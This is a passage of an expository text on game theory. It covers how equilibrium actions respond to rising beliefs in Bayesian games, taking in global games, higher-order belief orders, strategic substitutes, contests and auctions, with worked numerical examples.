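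The uniqueness condition holds when complementarity is weak, when costs vary widely, or when costs are highly correlated. With $\beta=1$, if everyone had the same known cost between 0 and 1, universal adoption and no adoption would both be equilibria. But with a correlation just below 1, there is only one equilibrium, and its threshold is close to 1/2. A person at the threshold then knows roughly what the others' costs are, but has almost no idea whether they are slightly above or below hers. She expects about half of the others to adopt wherever the threshold is, so its location hardly affects her choice.

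This is the idea behind global games, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993. They showed that adding a little private noise to a game with several equilibria can leave only one. Economists have since used games with this structure to study bank runs and currency attacks.

High correlation also weakens the effect of news about the mean cost. If $\rho=0.9$ in the example, lowering the mean cost from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the threshold only from 0.50 to 0.51, because players infer the others' costs mostly from their own.

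### Equilibria between the extremes

If costs vary less, the adoption game has several equilibria. With independent costs, $\beta=1$ and $\sigma=0.25$, there are three thresholds:

| Mean cost | Least equilibrium | Middle equilibrium | Greatest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.98 |

When the mean cost falls, the least and greatest thresholds rise, as the theorem requires, but the middle one falls. At the old middle threshold of 0.50, 58% of people would now adopt, so a person with a cost of 0.50 is no longer indifferent. The threshold has to fall to restore indifference, because near the middle, lowering it reduces the share who adopt by more than it reduces the marginal person's cost.

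It is hard to see how people would reach this new equilibrium. If they start from the old threshold of 0.50 and keep best responding, the threshold rises to 0.58, 0.70 and 0.84, and ends at 0.98. Vives and Vravosinos describe a general result that Federico Echenique proved in 2002. Suppose a parameter raises the gain from higher actions, and an equilibrium varies continuously with it. If the equilibrium does not rise with the parameter, it is unstable. That instability is a good reason to disregard the middle equilibrium in the adoption game.

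But it does not cover every equilibrium between the extremes. Some of these equilibria are not monotone in type, and a higher belief can then lower best responses. Suppose two firms each choose between an old technical standard (0) and a new one (1). Choosing 1 instead of 0 raises a firm's payoff by 1 if its rival chooses 1 and lowers it by 1 if the rival chooses 0. Each firm is small or large and knows only its own size. Its rival is the same size with probability 0.9.

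These payoffs and beliefs meet all three conditions. In the greatest equilibrium every firm chooses 1, and in the least every firm chooses 0. But it is also an equilibrium for small firms to choose 1 and large firms to choose 0, since each firm expects a rival of its own size. This equilibrium is stable because every firm strictly prefers its choice.

Now suppose a small firm's belief that its rival is large rises from 0.1 to 0.6, and a large firm's rises from 0.9 to 0.95. A small firm then expects its rival to choose the new standard with probability only 0.4, so it switches to the old one, and everyone ends up at the least equilibrium. Echenique's result does not apply here because the higher belief has lowered a best response. The step in the proof that compares $B'(s_k)$ with $B(s_k)$ needs monotone strategies for the same reason.

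The greatest equilibrium may also be a poor prediction. He, Sun and Xu (2026), in *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection*, give an example in which it consists of weakly dominated actions, meaning that some other action is never worse and sometimes better. The same happens in a simple game that pays each of two players 1 if both choose the low action and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the high action is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone. But the low action pays more if the other player chooses low, and the same if the other player chooses high.

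He and colleagues propose keeping only equilibria that are monotone and "perfect", which means that each action remains a best response when opponents have a tiny chance of choosing any action by mistake. They prove that such an equilibrium exists in games with complementary actions, actions that complement types, and affiliated types. In the simple game, both players choose the low action in this equilibrium. But a monotone perfect equilibrium need not be the greatest or the least equilibrium, so the theorem of Vives and Van Zandt does not determine which way it moves when beliefs rise.

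### Monotone equilibria without complementary actions

Many games have equilibria in monotone strategies even though the players' actions are not complements. Athey proved in 2001 that such an equilibrium exists if each player's expected payoff has single crossing in her own action and type whenever her opponents use monotone strategies. With finitely many actions, a monotone strategy is a list of cutoffs, the types at which the player switches to a higher action. Athey used a fixed-point theorem to show that there are cutoffs for all players that are best responses to one another. In 2003, David McAdams extended the result to types and actions with several dimensions.

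Both proofs rely on showing that a player's monotone best responses form a convex set. Reny (2011), in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, found that convexity is unnecessary. If two strategies are both best responses, a player who uses one for some types and the other for the rest is still best responding. Gradually moving the dividing line between these groups of types gives a continuous path from any monotone best response to the highest one, without leaving the set. A more general fixed-point theorem requires only this property. The argument needs a continuum of types, none with positive probability on its own, so that moving the line changes the strategy continuously. The method of repeated best responses in games of complements has no such requirement and works with, for example, three types.

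Auctions are the main application, but they often fail the complements condition, and Reny explains why. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, a bidder may raise her bid if a high-value rival starts to bid slightly more, but lower it if that rival starts to bid much more. By lowering her bid, she gives up some chance of winning to pay less when she does win.

These theorems establish that a monotone equilibrium exists, but they do not provide a greatest or least one, or show which way equilibrium actions move when beliefs rise. For example, putting a minus sign before $a_j/2$ in the effort game makes efforts substitutes. When the mean belief is 2, each player's equilibrium effort is her type minus 0.67, so higher types still do more. If the mean belief rises to 2.3, her effort becomes her type minus 0.77. Every type's effort falls, even though the equilibrium is monotone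 in type both before and after the change.

Under single crossing, small mistakes can also destroy an equilibrium. In another example from He and colleagues, two players each choose a low or a high action. Player 1's gain from the high action rises with her own type if player 2 chooses low, and falls with it if player 2 chooses high. In the game's only monotone equilibrium, these effects cancel exactly, so every type of player 1 is indifferent. With even the slightest chance of a mistake, low types prefer the high action and high types prefer the low one, which increasing differences would rule out.

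### When there is only one equilibrium

Many of these difficulties disappear when a game that meets the three conditions has only one equilibrium, because that equilibrium must be monotone and cannot fall when beliefs rise.

Mason and Valentinyi (2003), in *Independence and Heterogeneity in Games of Incomplete Information*, show that variety among players can ensure a unique equilibrium even when actions are not complements. In their basic model, each player chooses whether to act, and the gain from acting is the player's own type plus an effect of the others' choices that varies by at most $k$. Types are normally distributed, as in the adoption game. When types are independent, the condition for uniqueness is $k/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})<1$, which is Vives's condition with $k$ in place of $\beta$.

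With correlated types, Mason and Valentinyi need a further condition:

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\rho}>\frac{k}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

This condition ensures that a higher type gains more from acting, whatever strategies the others use. Without it, a higher type might expect others to behave so differently that she would rather not act. For $k=\sigma=1$, the condition requires a correlation below about 0.93. In the adoption game, by contrast, more correlation only makes uniqueness easier to obtain, because complementary actions guarantee that the greatest and least equilibria are monotone.

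Su and Xu (2026), in *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium*, give a condition on payoffs under which the equilibrium is unique, whatever the distribution of types. It applies to games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions and the benefit of raising one's own action further falls steadily. With two players, let $m_1$ be the most that player 1 would change her action for each unit of change in player 2's, and define $m_2$ likewise. The equilibrium is unique if $m_1m_2<1$. With more players, it is unique if the matrix of these maximum responses has a spectral radius below 1, so that the effects of any change die out as players keep responding to one another.

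In the effort game, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are both 1/2, so each round of the feedback is half as large as the last. But one player may respond more than one for one. The two responses are 2 and 0.4 in one of Su and Xu's examples, so a change shrinks by a fifth each time it passes through both players. The condition covers substitutes as well as complements. When the game also has complementary actions and monotone best responses, Su and Xu use the procedure of Vives and Van Zandt to construct the greatest and least equilibria, and show that the two coincide under their condition.

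## Must beliefs about other players' beliefs rise too?

In the theorem of Vives and Van Zandt, everyone knows how everyone's beliefs have changed. Often only one player learns something, and the others may not know that she has. Suppose in the effort game, player 1 comes to think her rival's mean type is 2.3 instead of 2, while player 2 still thinks player 1's mean type is 2.

If player 2 does not know about the change, he keeps playing his type plus 2. Player 1 then expects an effort of 4.3 and plays her type plus 2.15, so she adds 0.15. If the change is common knowledge, each player $i$ plays her or his type plus a constant $c_i$, where

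$$c_1=\frac{2.3+c_2}{2},\qquad c_2=\frac{2+c_1}{2}.$$

The solution is $c_1=2.2$ and $c_2=2.1$, so player 1 adds 0.20 and player 2 adds 0.10. Player 2 works harder even though he has learned only what player 1 thinks of him and nothing about her ability.

There are many cases in between. If player 2 finds out about the change but player 1 does not know that he has, player 1 adds 0.15 to her effort and player 2 adds 0.075 to his. If she then learns that he found out, without his noticing, she adds 0.1875 instead. Effort rises in all these cases because neither player comes to expect less of the other. Effort may not rise, however, if a player becomes more optimistic but thinks that her rival has become more pessimistic.

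### Expecting more and doing less

To see this, replace the private types with a state $s$ that affects both players, such as the number of tourists who will visit the street with the two shops. Player $i$'s payoff is now $a_i(s+a_j/2)-a_i^2/2$, and her best response is

$$a_i=E_i[s]+E_i[a_j]/2,$$

where $E_i$ is her expectation.

Ada is sure that $s=2$ and thinks that this is commonly believed. She therefore chooses an effort of 4 and expects her rival to do the same. Bea is sure that $s=2.5$, but she is also sure that her rival takes $s=1$ to be commonly believed. Such a rival chooses 2, so Bea chooses $2.5+1=3.5$. Bea makes less effort than Ada even though she is more optimistic about the state.

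Substituting each player's best response into the other's shows how much each layer of belief counts:

$$a_1=E_1[s]+\tfrac12E_1E_2[s]+\tfrac14E_1E_2E_1[s]+\dots$$

The second term contains what player 1 expects player 2 to expect, the third what she expects him to expect her to expect, and so on. The weights add up to 2, so a player's own expectation of the state has half the total weight, and the later terms together have the other half. Golub and Morris (2020), in *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions*, study such chains of expectations in networks of players, and show that they determine behaviour in coordination games and in some financial markets.

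Bea and her rival disagree in a way that no common prior could produce, since she is certain of something about him that he is certain is false about her. But reversals can also occur with a common prior. Suppose player 2 sees a forecast, which is good or bad with equal probability. After a bad forecast, $s$ is 1 with probability 0.8 and 2.5 with probability 0.2. After a good one, $s$ is 2 or 3 with equal probability. Player 1 sees both the forecast and $s$, and this setup is common knowledge. In equilibrium, player 1 plays $s$ plus the mean of $s$ given the forecast, which is 1.3 after a bad forecast and 2.5 after a good one. She therefore plays less when $s=2.5$ after a bad forecast (3.8) than when $s=2$ after a good one (4.5).

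### Belief hierarchies

A player's belief hierarchy is an infinite list of beliefs. Her first-order belief is about the state. Her second-order belief is a joint belief about the state and the other players' first-order beliefs. Her third-order belief also covers their second-order beliefs, and so on.

With Harsanyi's types, we don't have to write this list out. We only need to give each type a belief about the state and the other players' types. Bea's beliefs can be described with three types: Bea herself, a pessimistic player 2 and a pessimistic player 1. Bea is sure that $s=2.5$ and that she faces the pessimistic player 2. Each pessimist is sure that $s=1$ and that they face the other pessimist. Together, these beliefs determine what Bea thinks at every level.

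In Kunimoto and Yamashita's order of *common certainty of optimism*, type $t'$ is higher than type $t$ if its belief first-order stochastically dominates that of $t$ at every level of the hierarchy. That is, $t'$ is more optimistic about the state, more optimistic that the others are optimistic about the state, and so on. (They call this "common optimism" in the published article of 2020.) Bea is above Ada at the first level and below her at the second, so the order does not rank them.

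Since the beliefs are joint, it also matters how a player thinks the state and her rival's beliefs are related, as it did for the matched and split beliefs about two opponents. For example, if good and bad states are equally likely, one player may think her rival is optimistic exactly when the state is good, while another thinks her rival is optimistic exactly when it is bad. The order does not rank these two players' beliefs.

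### Why optimism at every level is enough

Kunimoto and Yamashita consider supermodular games, in which the gain from a higher action never falls when the other players' actions or the state rise. Types affect payoffs only through beliefs. In any such game, under some technical conditions, a type higher in their order takes at least as high an action as a lower type does, in both the greatest and the least equilibrium. The proof repeatedly applies best responses, as Vives and Van Zandt's does, here working up from the lowest actions, and each round uses one more level of belief.

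1. Let every type start at the lowest action. When a player responds to this, the others' types do not matter, because they all do the same thing. Only her belief about the state matters. If it rises in the sense of dominance, her response does not fall.
2. In the next round, the others' actions depend on their first-order beliefs and never fall when those beliefs rise. The gain from a higher action therefore never falls when the state or the others' first-order beliefs rise. A player whose second-order belief is higher expects at least as large a gain, so her response is at least as high.
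3. In the same way, the responses in round $k$ depend only on beliefs up to level $k$, and never fall when these rise. If one type's beliefs dominate another's at every level, its action is at least as high in every round, and hence in the limit.

For Ada and Bea, starting from an effort of 0, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Ada's effort | Bea's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
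| 3 | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 3.375 |
| Limit | 4 | 3.5 |

Bea is ahead in round 1, where only her belief about the state matters. She loses her lead in round 2, where her low estimate of her rival's expectations also matters, and falls behind in round 3.

In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and Stephen Morris defined *interim correlated rationalizability*, which identifies the actions consistent with a player's belief hierarchy and common belief in rationality. As with the rationalizable strategies of Milgrom and Roberts, the least and greatest equilibria bound these actions. In *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*, Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025) extend this result to populations so large that no single player affects the total. They find these bounds without an order on types, which is needed only to determine which types play higher.

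Kunimoto and Yamashita apply their order to trade between people who disagree. A seller can sell an asset at a fixed price to a buyer, and the asset is worth the same to both, so whatever one gains the other loses. Each must first pay a cost to enter the market. With a common prior, they never trade in equilibrium. Without one, a seller who is sure the asset is worth less than the price may enter if she thinks the buyer is equally sure it is worth more. If she thinks he agrees with her about the value, she stays out because she expects him to stay out. For trade to occur, she must be optimistic about her own gain and believe that he is optimistic about his.

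If a trader would lose from the trade, the other trader's entry lowers her gain from entering. The game is therefore not supermodular for all beliefs, although Kunimoto and Yamashita treat it as if it were, and their theorem covers only traders who rule out such losses for themselves.

### A game that reveals every level of belief

Kunimoto and Yamashita prove that no weaker condition on hierarchies works for every supermodular game. They do this by constructing a single game, which they call the optimism-elicitation game, in which a type's action is higher only if its beliefs are higher at every level.

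With one player, it is a set of bets on the state $\theta$. The player sees a list of upper sets $U_1,U_2,\dots$, which are events such as "the state is at least 2", and reports a number $\beta_n$ between 0 and 1 for each. In the simplified form that Kunimoto and Yamashita presented in a 2018 talk, her payoff is

$$\sum_n \mu_n\left[\beta_n\mathbf 1\{\theta\in U_n\}-\frac{\beta_n^2}{2}\right],$$

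where $\mathbf 1\{\theta\in U_n\}$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and the $\mu_n$ are positive weights. Raising $\beta_n$ slightly brings her the probability of $U_n$ and costs her $\beta_n$ per unit, so her best report is exactly the probability of $U_n$.

If the state is 1, 2 or 3, only the events "at least 2" and "3" matter. A player with the belief $(0.4,\,0.2,\,0.4)$ reports probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for these events, and a player with the dominating belief $(0.3,\,0.3,\,0.4)$ reports 0.7 and 0.4. A player with the belief $(0.3,\,0.4,\,0.3)$ reports 0.7 and 0.3, which can't be ranked against 0.6 and 0.4 because the first report is higher and the second is lower. One belief dominates another exactly when it leads to reports that are at least as high for both events. The game is supermodular because raising the report for an event adds more to a player's payoff when the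 state is in that event than when it is below it.

With several players, each also bets on the others' reports. The others' bets on the state reveal their first-order beliefs, so a player's bets on those bets reveal her second-order belief. Bets on these second-order bets reveal third-order beliefs, and so on, with smaller stakes at each level so that the total stays finite. Truthful reporting is the only rationalizable strategy. Bea reports 1 for "the state is at least 2.5", where Ada reports 0. But Bea reports 0 and Ada reports 1 for "my rival reports 1 for 'the state is at least 2'".

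This game is unlikely to arise outside a proof, and a failure of the order means only that at least one of a type's bets is lower. But an analyst who knows only that a game is supermodular cannot rule out that the lower bet is the one that matters. Kunimoto and Yamashita suggest that their order could be useful in mechanism design, where the designer chooses the game and might pick any supermodular one.

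### When types already have an order

The theorem of Vives and Van Zandt builds belief hierarchies implicitly into the order on types, by assuming that a higher type has a higher belief about the others' types. If player 1 comes to think that player 2's type is higher, she therefore thinks that he holds a higher belief about her type, and that he expects her to hold a higher belief about his. One comparison of beliefs about types thus implies comparisons at every level of the hierarchy.

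Kunimoto and Yamashita show how to translate between the two approaches. If the state is the profile of all players' types, a type that is higher for Vives and Van Zandt is also higher in the order of common certainty of optimism. Conversely, one can take belief hierarchies as types and treat the state as the type of an extra player who makes no choices. The order of common certainty of optimism is then the kind of order that Vives and Van Zandt assume. The main difference is that an analyst using Vives and Van Zandt's approach must supply an order on types under which higher types have higher beliefs, while Kunimoto and Yamashita require only an order on states. Vives and Van Zandt, however, let types affect payoffs directly.

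A secret change of belief also fits the approach of Vives and Van Zandt. In the effort game, we can split each of player 1's types into an uninformed version, which thinks that player 2's mean type is 2, and an informed version, which thinks it is 2.3. Player 2 is sure that he faces an uninformed version. If we rank the informed version above the uninformed one, beliefs rise with type, so the informed player works at least as hard. No such order can rank Bea above Ada, because Bea would need to hold the higher belief about her rival's type, but she expects a rival who is more pessimistic at every level than the one Ada expects.

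### When the game is fixed

In a particular game, higher-order beliefs may matter much less. If players' payoffs do not depend on one another's actions, only first-order beliefs matter. Kunimoto and Yamashita point out that if $R$ rounds of eliminating dominated strategies solve a game, beliefs above level $R$ are irrelevant. They conjecture that in other games, one could rank types by the actions they take in each round, which would rank more types than comparing their whole beliefs would.

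In the effort game with a common state, a player's effort rises if and only if the weighted sum of expectations does, so any two hierarchies can be compared. If Bea is sure that her rival takes $s=x$ to be commonly believed, she plays $2.5+x$, which is more than Ada's 4 whenever $x$ is above 1.5. Bea's rival can therefore be somewhat more pessimistic than Ada's, and Bea will still play more than Ada. Expectations of very high order hardly matter, since a fifth-order expectation has a sixteenth of the weight of a first-order one.

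Higher-order expectations matter more when complementarities are stronger. If a player adds $m$ to her effort for each unit she expects from her rival, the weights on successive levels of expectation are $1, m, m^2$ and so on, and her own expectation of the state has a share $1-m$ of the total weight. Suppose a player expects $s=2$, expects her rival to expect 2.1, expects him to expect her to expect 2.2, and so on. If every expectation were 2 instead, she would choose 4 with $m=0.5$ and 20 with $m=0.9$, but the rising expectations increase these choices to 4.2 and 29. Golub and Morris characterise when slight optimism about other traders' expectations spreads in this way and leads to extreme asset prices.

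In games with several equilibria, even high-order beliefs (beliefs about beliefs about beliefs, and so on) can determine what a player does. *Beliefs and rationalizability in games with complementarities* (Mathevet, 2012) cites a theorem that Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2007. For any rationalizable action of any type, some perturbation of the type's beliefs makes that action the only rationalizable one.

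### Global games

Global games are the best-known application of this sensitivity. In an example that goes back to Carlsson and van Damme, two players decide whether to invest. A player who invests earns $\theta$ if the other also invests and $\theta-1$ if not, while a player who stays out earns 0. When both know that $\theta$ is between 0 and 1, both investing and both staying out are equilibria.

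Suppose instead that each player sees $\theta$ with a private error, uniform between $-0.1$ and 0.1, and that all values of $\theta$ over a wide range are equally likely beforehand. A player with a signal above 1 expects $\theta$ to be above 1, so she invests whatever the other does. A player with a signal of exactly 1 thinks the other's signal is above 1 with probability 1/2. She therefore gains at least 0.5 on average from investing, and players with slightly lower signals also gain. This makes investing the only sensible choice for signals above 0.89. Once players expect this of each other, it is also the only sensible choice above 0.81, then above 0.75, and eventually above 0.5. The same argument, starting from low signals, shows that players with signals below 0.5 stay out.

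Hoffmann and Sabarwal (2018), in *Monotone Global Games*, call this a contagion argument, because actions that are dominant in some states "infect" behaviour in states where they are not. The contagion works through players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. A player with a signal of 0.7 is sure that $\theta$ is below 1, but she cannot rule out that the other player has a signal of 0.85, and a player with that signal could not rule out that the first player's signal is above 1.

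Mathevet explains why the equilibrium is unique using type-sensitivity, his term for how strongly a player's beliefs respond to her own signal. Suppose there were two equilibrium thresholds. A player whose signal is at the higher threshold expects a higher $\theta$ than a player whose signal is at the lower one, which makes investing more attractive to her. If she also expects her opponent's signal to be higher by as much as her own, she thinks her opponent is just as likely to be above the threshold as in the lower equilibrium. She would then strictly prefer to invest, but a player at an equilibrium threshold must be indifferent, so the two thresholds cannot both be equilibria.

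This argument fails if players rely heavily on their prior. Let $\theta$ be normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and let the signal errors be normal too. The table compares a player at a threshold of 1.5 with one at a threshold of 0.5.

| Standard deviation of the error | Change in expected $\theta$ | Change in the chance that the other invests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $+0.50$ | $-0.50$ |
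| 0.01 | $+0.99$ | $-0.26$ |

With the larger error, a player who sees 1.5 thinks this is mostly luck. She expects both $\theta$ and the other player's signal to be about 1, so she is almost certain that the other player is below the threshold. The two changes cancel, and both thresholds are equilibria, as is $-0.5$. With the smaller error, she follows her signal, and only the threshold of 0.5 remains an equilibrium. The payoffs have the same complementarities in both cases, but a player who is sensitive to her signal acts almost as if they were weaker, because a shift in everyone's threshold has little effect on what she expects of the other player.

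Mathevet uses this to derive a limit on how far apart two rationalizable strategies can be. The limit shrinks as players become more type-sensitive, and it holds without a common prior or even Bayesian updating. But it can be loose. For essentially the example with the smaller error, Mathevet calculates a limit of about 0.4, although there is only one equilibrium.

Optimism about the other player's signal can also change behaviour when nobody's view of $\theta$ changes. Mathevet discusses a model by Sergei Izmalkov and Muhamet Yildiz in which each investor thinks that the other's signal is higher than her own with some probability $q$, which need not be 1/2. If all values of $\theta$ are again equally likely beforehand, the threshold is $1-q$. When $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 for both players, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so players with signals between these values now invest, although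 they expect the same $\theta$ as before. Mathevet's general result implies that the guaranteed effect of such optimism is smaller when players are more type-sensitive, because a slightly worse signal can then offset it.

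## When does a stronger opponent make a player hold back?

With strategic substitutes, a rival's effort makes a player's own effort less worthwhile, so expecting more from him is a reason to do less. In the version of the effort game with a minus sign before $a_j/2$, player $i$'s best response is

$$a_i=t_i-E[a_j]/2.$$

With independent types and a mean type of 2, each player chooses her type minus 0.67. Now player 1 comes to think that player 2's mean type is 2.3. If he does not know this, he carries on as before. She expects 0.3 more effort from him and cuts her own by 0.15. If the change is common knowledge, each player $i$ plays her or his type minus a constant $c_i$, where

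$$c_1=\frac{2.3-c_2}{2},\qquad c_2=\frac{2-c_1}{2}.$$

The solution is $c_1=0.87$ and $c_2=0.57$, so player 1 lowers her effort by 0.20 and player 2 raises his by 0.10. He works harder because he expects her to do less, not because he has learned anything new about her ability. She expects him to work harder, so she cuts back further. A reputation for strength therefore raises player 2's expected payoff, from 0.89 to 1.03 if he is of type 2, although he is no stronger than before.

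When both players come to expect a mean type of 2.3, each lowers her effort by only 0.10, because each raises her effort by half of any cut she expects from her rival. The first response is a cut of 0.15. As the players adjust to each other, the total cut becomes 0.075, then 0.1125, and eventually settles at 0.10. With complements, the feedback between the players doubled the first response.

But the two players need not both hold back. If player 1's estimate of her rival's mean type rises by 0.3 and player 2's estimate of his rival's rises by only 0.1, she cuts her effort by 0.17 and he raises his by 0.03. He also expects a stronger opponent, but the effort cut he expects from her affects his choice more.

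Van Sloun proves that with strategic substitutes, a belief that makes high choices by the others more likely lowers a player's own best choice. The proof assumes that the effect of one opponent's choice on her gain does not depend on the other opponents' choices. The effect in equilibrium is harder to determine because the players' responses counteract each other.

### Reversing one player's scale

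With two players, we can get around this with the trick of reversing one player's scale. Measure player 2's action by how much he holds back, $b_2=-a_2$. The payoffs are then

$$a_1(t_1+b_2/2)-a_1^2/2\quad\text{and}\quad b_2(-t_2+a_1/2)-b_2^2/2.$$

Both cross-derivatives are $+1/2$, so the game has strategic complements. Because player 2's type now enters with a minus sign, we have to reverse its scale too, which makes a "higher" type of player 2 a weaker one. The theorem of Vives and Van Zandt then applies.

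When player 1 starts to expect a stronger rival, her belief falls on the reversed scale. By the theorem, $a_1$ and $b_2$ both fall in the greatest and least equilibria, so player 1 does less and player 2 does more. This is why the changes of 0.20 and 0.10 are the same size as in the game with complements. But if both players start to expect a stronger rival, one belief falls on the new scales and the other rises. The theorem then doesn't apply, and the result depends on the sizes of the two changes, as in the example.

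If three players' actions are all substitutes for one another, reversing scales cannot make every pair complements. A pair of substitutes becomes complements only if we reverse exactly one of the two scales. If we reverse player 2's scale but not player 1's, we would have to reverse player 3's scale to make players 1 and 3 complements, but leave it unreversed to make players 2 and 3 complements. At least two players' scales are therefore both reversed or both unreversed, and those players' actions remain substitutes.

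The difficulty goes beyond notation, because knowing that all the effects on a player are negative does not settle whether he works harder or less hard. Suppose the example has a third player whose effort does not affect the other two, but who does less when either of them does more. When player 1 openly comes to expect a stronger player 2, player 3 faces 0.20 less effort from player 1 and 0.10 more from player 2. He works harder if the two matter equally to him, and less hard if player 2's effort matters more than twice as much as player 1's.

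Some results also hold with many players. Vives and Vravosinos describe games in which each player's payoff depends only on her own action and the total of everyone's actions, as when firms choose how much to produce for one market. An equilibrium exists if each player's best response falls as the others' total rises, and it is unique if the best response falls by less than one unit for each unit increase in that total. Both results are for players who know one another's payoffs.

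Reasoning from private signals also becomes less powerful. Hoffmann and Sabarwal extend the global games method to games with substitutes, and to games that mix substitutes with complements. To select an outcome, they require each player's action to be best whenever she believes the others will play their part with at least a certain probability. This requirement is harder to meet with more players, because each must consider the signals of all the others. If states and errors are uniformly distributed, a player in an $n$-player game can count on only a $1/n$ chance that every opponent's signal is no higher than hers. Hoffmann and Sabarwal also cite an example by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin in which the global games method fails to give a unique prediction under substitutes.

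### When strength is evidence of a strong rival

Reversing player 2's scale leaves independent types independent, but it causes a problem if types are affiliated, so that a strong player expects a strong rival. After the reversal, a higher type of player 1 expects a lower type of player 2, which violates the condition that beliefs rise with type. Leaving player 2's type as it was does not help, because his gain from holding back would then fall as his type rises. The reversal suits types that are negatively related, such as those of two teams recruiting from the same small pool of talent.

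In a simple example, two firms each decide whether to enter a market. Each firm is equally likely to be weak or strong and knows only its own type. Entry is worth 0.9 to a weak firm and 1.2 to a strong one, but a firm that enters loses 2 if the other also enters.

If types are independent and the rival enters only when strong, the possibility of facing the rival reduces an entrant's expected profit by 1. A strong firm still gains 0.2 on average from entering, while a weak one would lose 0.1, so it is an equilibrium for both firms to enter only when strong. If the firms instead have the same type with probability 0.9 and the rival still enters only when strong, the expected reduction is 1.8 for a strong firm, which stays out, and 0.2 for a weak firm, which enters. The strong firm holds back because its own strength is evidence that its rival is strong too. In one equilibrium of this game,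 one firm enters only when strong and the other only when weak.

### Contests

In a contest, players spend effort or money to win a prize, and the losers do not get theirs back. Lawsuits, lobbying and research races are common examples. In the simplest version, the lottery contest, each unit spent works like a ticket. If the prize is worth 100, a player who spends $a_i$ against a rival who spends $a_j$ has an expected payoff of

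$$100\,\frac{a_i}{a_i+a_j}-a_i.$$

One more unit of spending raises the first term by $100a_j/(a_i+a_j)^2$ and costs 1. Setting the two equal gives $(a_i+a_j)^2=100a_j$, so her best response is

$$a_i=\sqrt{100a_j}-a_j.$$

| Rival spends | Best response |
|---|---|
| 9 | 21 |
| 25 | 25 |
| 49 | 21 |
| 81 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Her spending rises until the rival spends 25 and then falls. Against a rival who spends little, she can win most of the time cheaply, and if the rival spends slightly more, it is worth spending more to stay ahead. Against a rival who spends heavily, each additional ticket raises her chance of winning so little that she starts to cut back. The cross-derivative of her payoff has the same sign as $a_i-a_j$, so the rival's spending is a complement to hers when she is ahead and a substitute when she is behind.

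A higher belief can therefore make a player spend more or less, however strictly we define "higher". Suppose rivals of types 1, 2 and 3 spend 9, 25 and 49. A player spends 21 if she is sure of type 1, 25 if she is sure of type 2, and 21 again if she is sure of type 3. Each of these beliefs is above the previous one in the likelihood ratio order. Smaller changes in belief can also raise or lower her spending. With the belief $(0.4,\,0.2,\,0.4)$ she spends 21.8. Moving a probability of 0.1 from type 1 to type 2 raises this to 22.2, and then moving 0.1 from type 2 to type 3 brings it back to 21.8.

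The same pattern appears in equilibrium. Let the players value the prize at $V_1$ and $V_2$, and let each know the other's value. The two conditions for a best response are $V_1a_2=(a_1+a_2)^2$ and $V_2a_1=(a_1+a_2)^2$. Spending is therefore proportional to value, and

$$a_1=\frac{V_1^2V_2}{(V_1+V_2)^2}.$$

A player who values the prize at 100 spends 25 against an equal, but only 22.2 against a rival who values it at either 50 or 200. She is coasting against the weaker rival, who spends 11.1, and discouraged by the stronger one, who spends 44.4. Someone who saw only her spending could not tell whether she was coasting or discouraged.

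### When the highest spender always wins

In a lottery contest, even a small spender may win by luck. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder always wins, and the losers pay their bids too. *Cross and Double Cross* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2007) shows that when the distribution from which all bidders' values are drawn rises in the likelihood ratio order, bidders with low values bid less and those with high values bid more.

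Two bidders have values drawn independently from a distribution $F$ with density $f$, and in equilibrium a bidder with value $x$ bids $\beta(x)$. A bidder with value $v$ who bids $\beta(x)$ wins with probability $F(x)$ and gets $vF(x)-\beta(x)$ on average. For $x=v$ to be her best choice, the bid must rise at the rate $\beta'(v)=vf(v)$.

With uniform values between 0 and 1, this gives a bid of $v^2/2$. If the distribution of values shifts up to $F(v)=v^2$, the bid becomes $2v^3/3$. Bidders with values below 0.75 then bid less, and those with values above 0.75 bid more. For example, the bid falls from 0.125 to 0.083 at a value of 0.5 and rises from 0.5 to 0.67 at a value of 1. A bidder with a low value is now less likely to face a rival she could beat by bidding a little more, and she pays her bid even if she loses. A bidder with a high value is more likely to face such a rival, so she has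 more reason to raise her bid.

Players may also hold back when their signals are correlated. Chi, Murto and Välimäki (2017), in *All-Pay Auctions with Affiliated Values*, analyse bidders who each receive a high or a low signal. A high signal suggests both that the prize is worth more and that competition is stronger. Because losers also pay their bids, the second effect can outweigh the first, and bids may not rise with the signal. The strong firm stays out of the market for the same reason.

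### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction, only the winner pays, so giving up is less attractive. But a bidder still has to decide how far below her value to bid.

Let $G(b)$ be her chance of winning with a bid of $b$, which with one rival is the chance that he bids less. If her value is $v$, she maximises $(v-b)\,G(b)$. Raising her bid from $b$ to $b'$ pays when

$$\frac{G(b')}{G(b)}>\frac{v-b}{v-b'}.$$

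The left side is the factor by which her chance of winning grows, and the right side is the factor by which her profit from winning shrinks. For small increases, this becomes the condition

$$\frac{g(b)}{G(b)}=\frac{1}{v-b},$$

where $g$ is the density of the rival's bids. The left side is the reverse hazard rate, the chance that his bid is right at $b$, given that it is no higher.

If a new belief about the rival's bids is higher in the reverse hazard rate order, the ratio $G(b')/G(b)$ is at least as large as before for every pair of bids $b'>b$. Any increase in her bid that raised her expected payoff before still does, so her best bid does not fall. For example, if the rival's bids are uniform between 0 and 1, then $G(b)=b$, her first-order condition is $1/b=1/(v-b)$, and she bids $v/2$. If his bids tend to be higher, with $G(b)=b^2$, the condition becomes $2/b=1/(v-b)$, and she bids $2v/3$.

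Dominance does not guarantee this. A bidder with value 3 can bid 0, 1, 2 or 3, and she wins ties. The table shows her chance of winning and her expected profit before and after she comes to expect higher bids from her rival.

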